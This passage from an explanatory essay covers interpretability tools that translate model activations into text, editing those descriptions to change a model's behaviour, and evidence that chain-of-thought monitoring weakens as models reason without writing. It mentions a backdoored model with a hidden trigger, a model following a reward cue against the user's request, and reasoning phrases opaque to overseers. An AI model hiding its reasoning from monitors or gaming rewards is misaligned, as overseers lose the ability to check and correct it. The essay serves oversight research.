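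In the toy model's terms, a tool like this can turn unreadable error into readable error when the overseer would recognise the fault from a description. The audit tests that case, but not whether the tool can describe a fault for which English has no words. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a model may be unable to put some information into words, and that they are uncertain whether their method would detect it. Their example is a model with a hidden trigger that it can't report but that researchers can find by other means.

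### Sending a correction back

To correct an agent, overseers also need a way to turn their words into changes in the agent. The reconstructor, which converts text into activations, offers a simple version of this. When Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a couplet about a man who grabbed a carrot, the descriptions suggested that it was already planning to end the next line with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the description to be about a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference to the model's own activations. The model then often ended the line with "mouse" or "house", but the method succeeded only about half the time and some of the new lines made little sense.

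In another experiment, a user asked for an odd number but the instructions said that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description of its activations made the model much more likely to give an odd one. Since the edit didn't mention odd numbers, it appears to have changed what the model believed about the reward. The behaviour was sensitive to small details, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it with the public version.

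A person can sometimes change what a model does by reading one of its beliefs and rewriting it in English. To correct P this way, the overseer would need a description of P to edit.

### What interpretability teams now aim for

Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly for a complete account of how neural networks work. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that this has proved difficult and that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within about 18 months. Translating a model's internal activity into text is proving tractable, and Anthropic already uses tools that do this to help monitor its models. Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary defence.

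Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes the team's move from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems on which it can measure progress.

Gillen hoped for designs that would let developers verify an agent's beliefs and desires. Developers can't do that with descriptions that are often right about the theme and wrong about the details, but they can use them to decide where to look. In the Russian case, the proof came from the training data, after the description had prompted the search.

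Some newer tools give shorter answers. The J-lens displays the concepts in a model's middle layers as words from the model's vocabulary. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report a version that more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning. If a model is adding two numbers before multiplying by a third, such a tool might show the sum. But it can show a concept only through existing words, the limitation that Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim want to remove.

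### Reasoning that models do not write down

An overseer can sometimes follow a language model's thinking without special tools, by reading its chain of thought. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), by researchers from several AI companies and institutes, describes this as a unique but possibly fragile opportunity for AI safety. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring a model's written reasoning can be much more effective than monitoring only its actions and answers. This approach assumes that the reasoning behind an action appears in the text, and changes in models are making that assumption less safe.

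Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) found in OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* that models with lower perplexity are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. For example, a model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. Developers try to lower perplexity because better prediction generally makes a model more capable, so models become better at unwritten reasoning without anyone aiming for it.

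Some changes to a model's architecture have the same effect. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) gives the example of looped transformers, which pass their activations through the same layers several times and so can do more computation before producing each word. draganover wants every leading developer to publish how its models' unwritten reasoning changes with perplexity, as OpenAI has done.

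Wang and colleagues also measured how well models can control what their written reasoning contains. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding its results, and training on text from other models can both increase this control. Neither this control nor unwritten reasoning is a perfect measure of how easily people can monitor a model, but the researchers expect monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent.

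Other developers and government testers have reported findings consistent with this. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra's reasoning harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports from tests at the UK AI Security Institute that many of the properties that let people oversee frontier models are weakening, some faster than expected.

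Training can also make a model's reasoning easier to monitor. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose rewarding a model when its written reasoning is informative about its output. They measure this by mutual information, the average amount that reading the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. If an answer is equally likely to be yes or no, and the reasoning lets a reader predict it nine times in ten, the reasoning provides about 0.53 of a possible 1 bit. They tried this on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor for different reasons, and all three improved. Models whose reasoning had not become harder to monitor also improved in some respects.

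The method needs no labels from an overseer, which is an advantage when she can't judge the output. But it doesn't require the reasoning to be informative to her. If the water agent wrote "Tuesday conditions" whenever P was high and then always chose the cheaper schedule, the engineers could learn to predict the schedule perfectly from that phrase without knowing what the agent had noticed.

These studies test whether a model's reasoning is visible, mostly on tasks that people understand. But less visible reasoning could also let a model make more use of concepts that people can't read. A model that has to write down each step must put it into words, even if it uses some of them oddly. If it can take many steps before it writes anything, it can use a concept with no name in each step and write only the conclusion.
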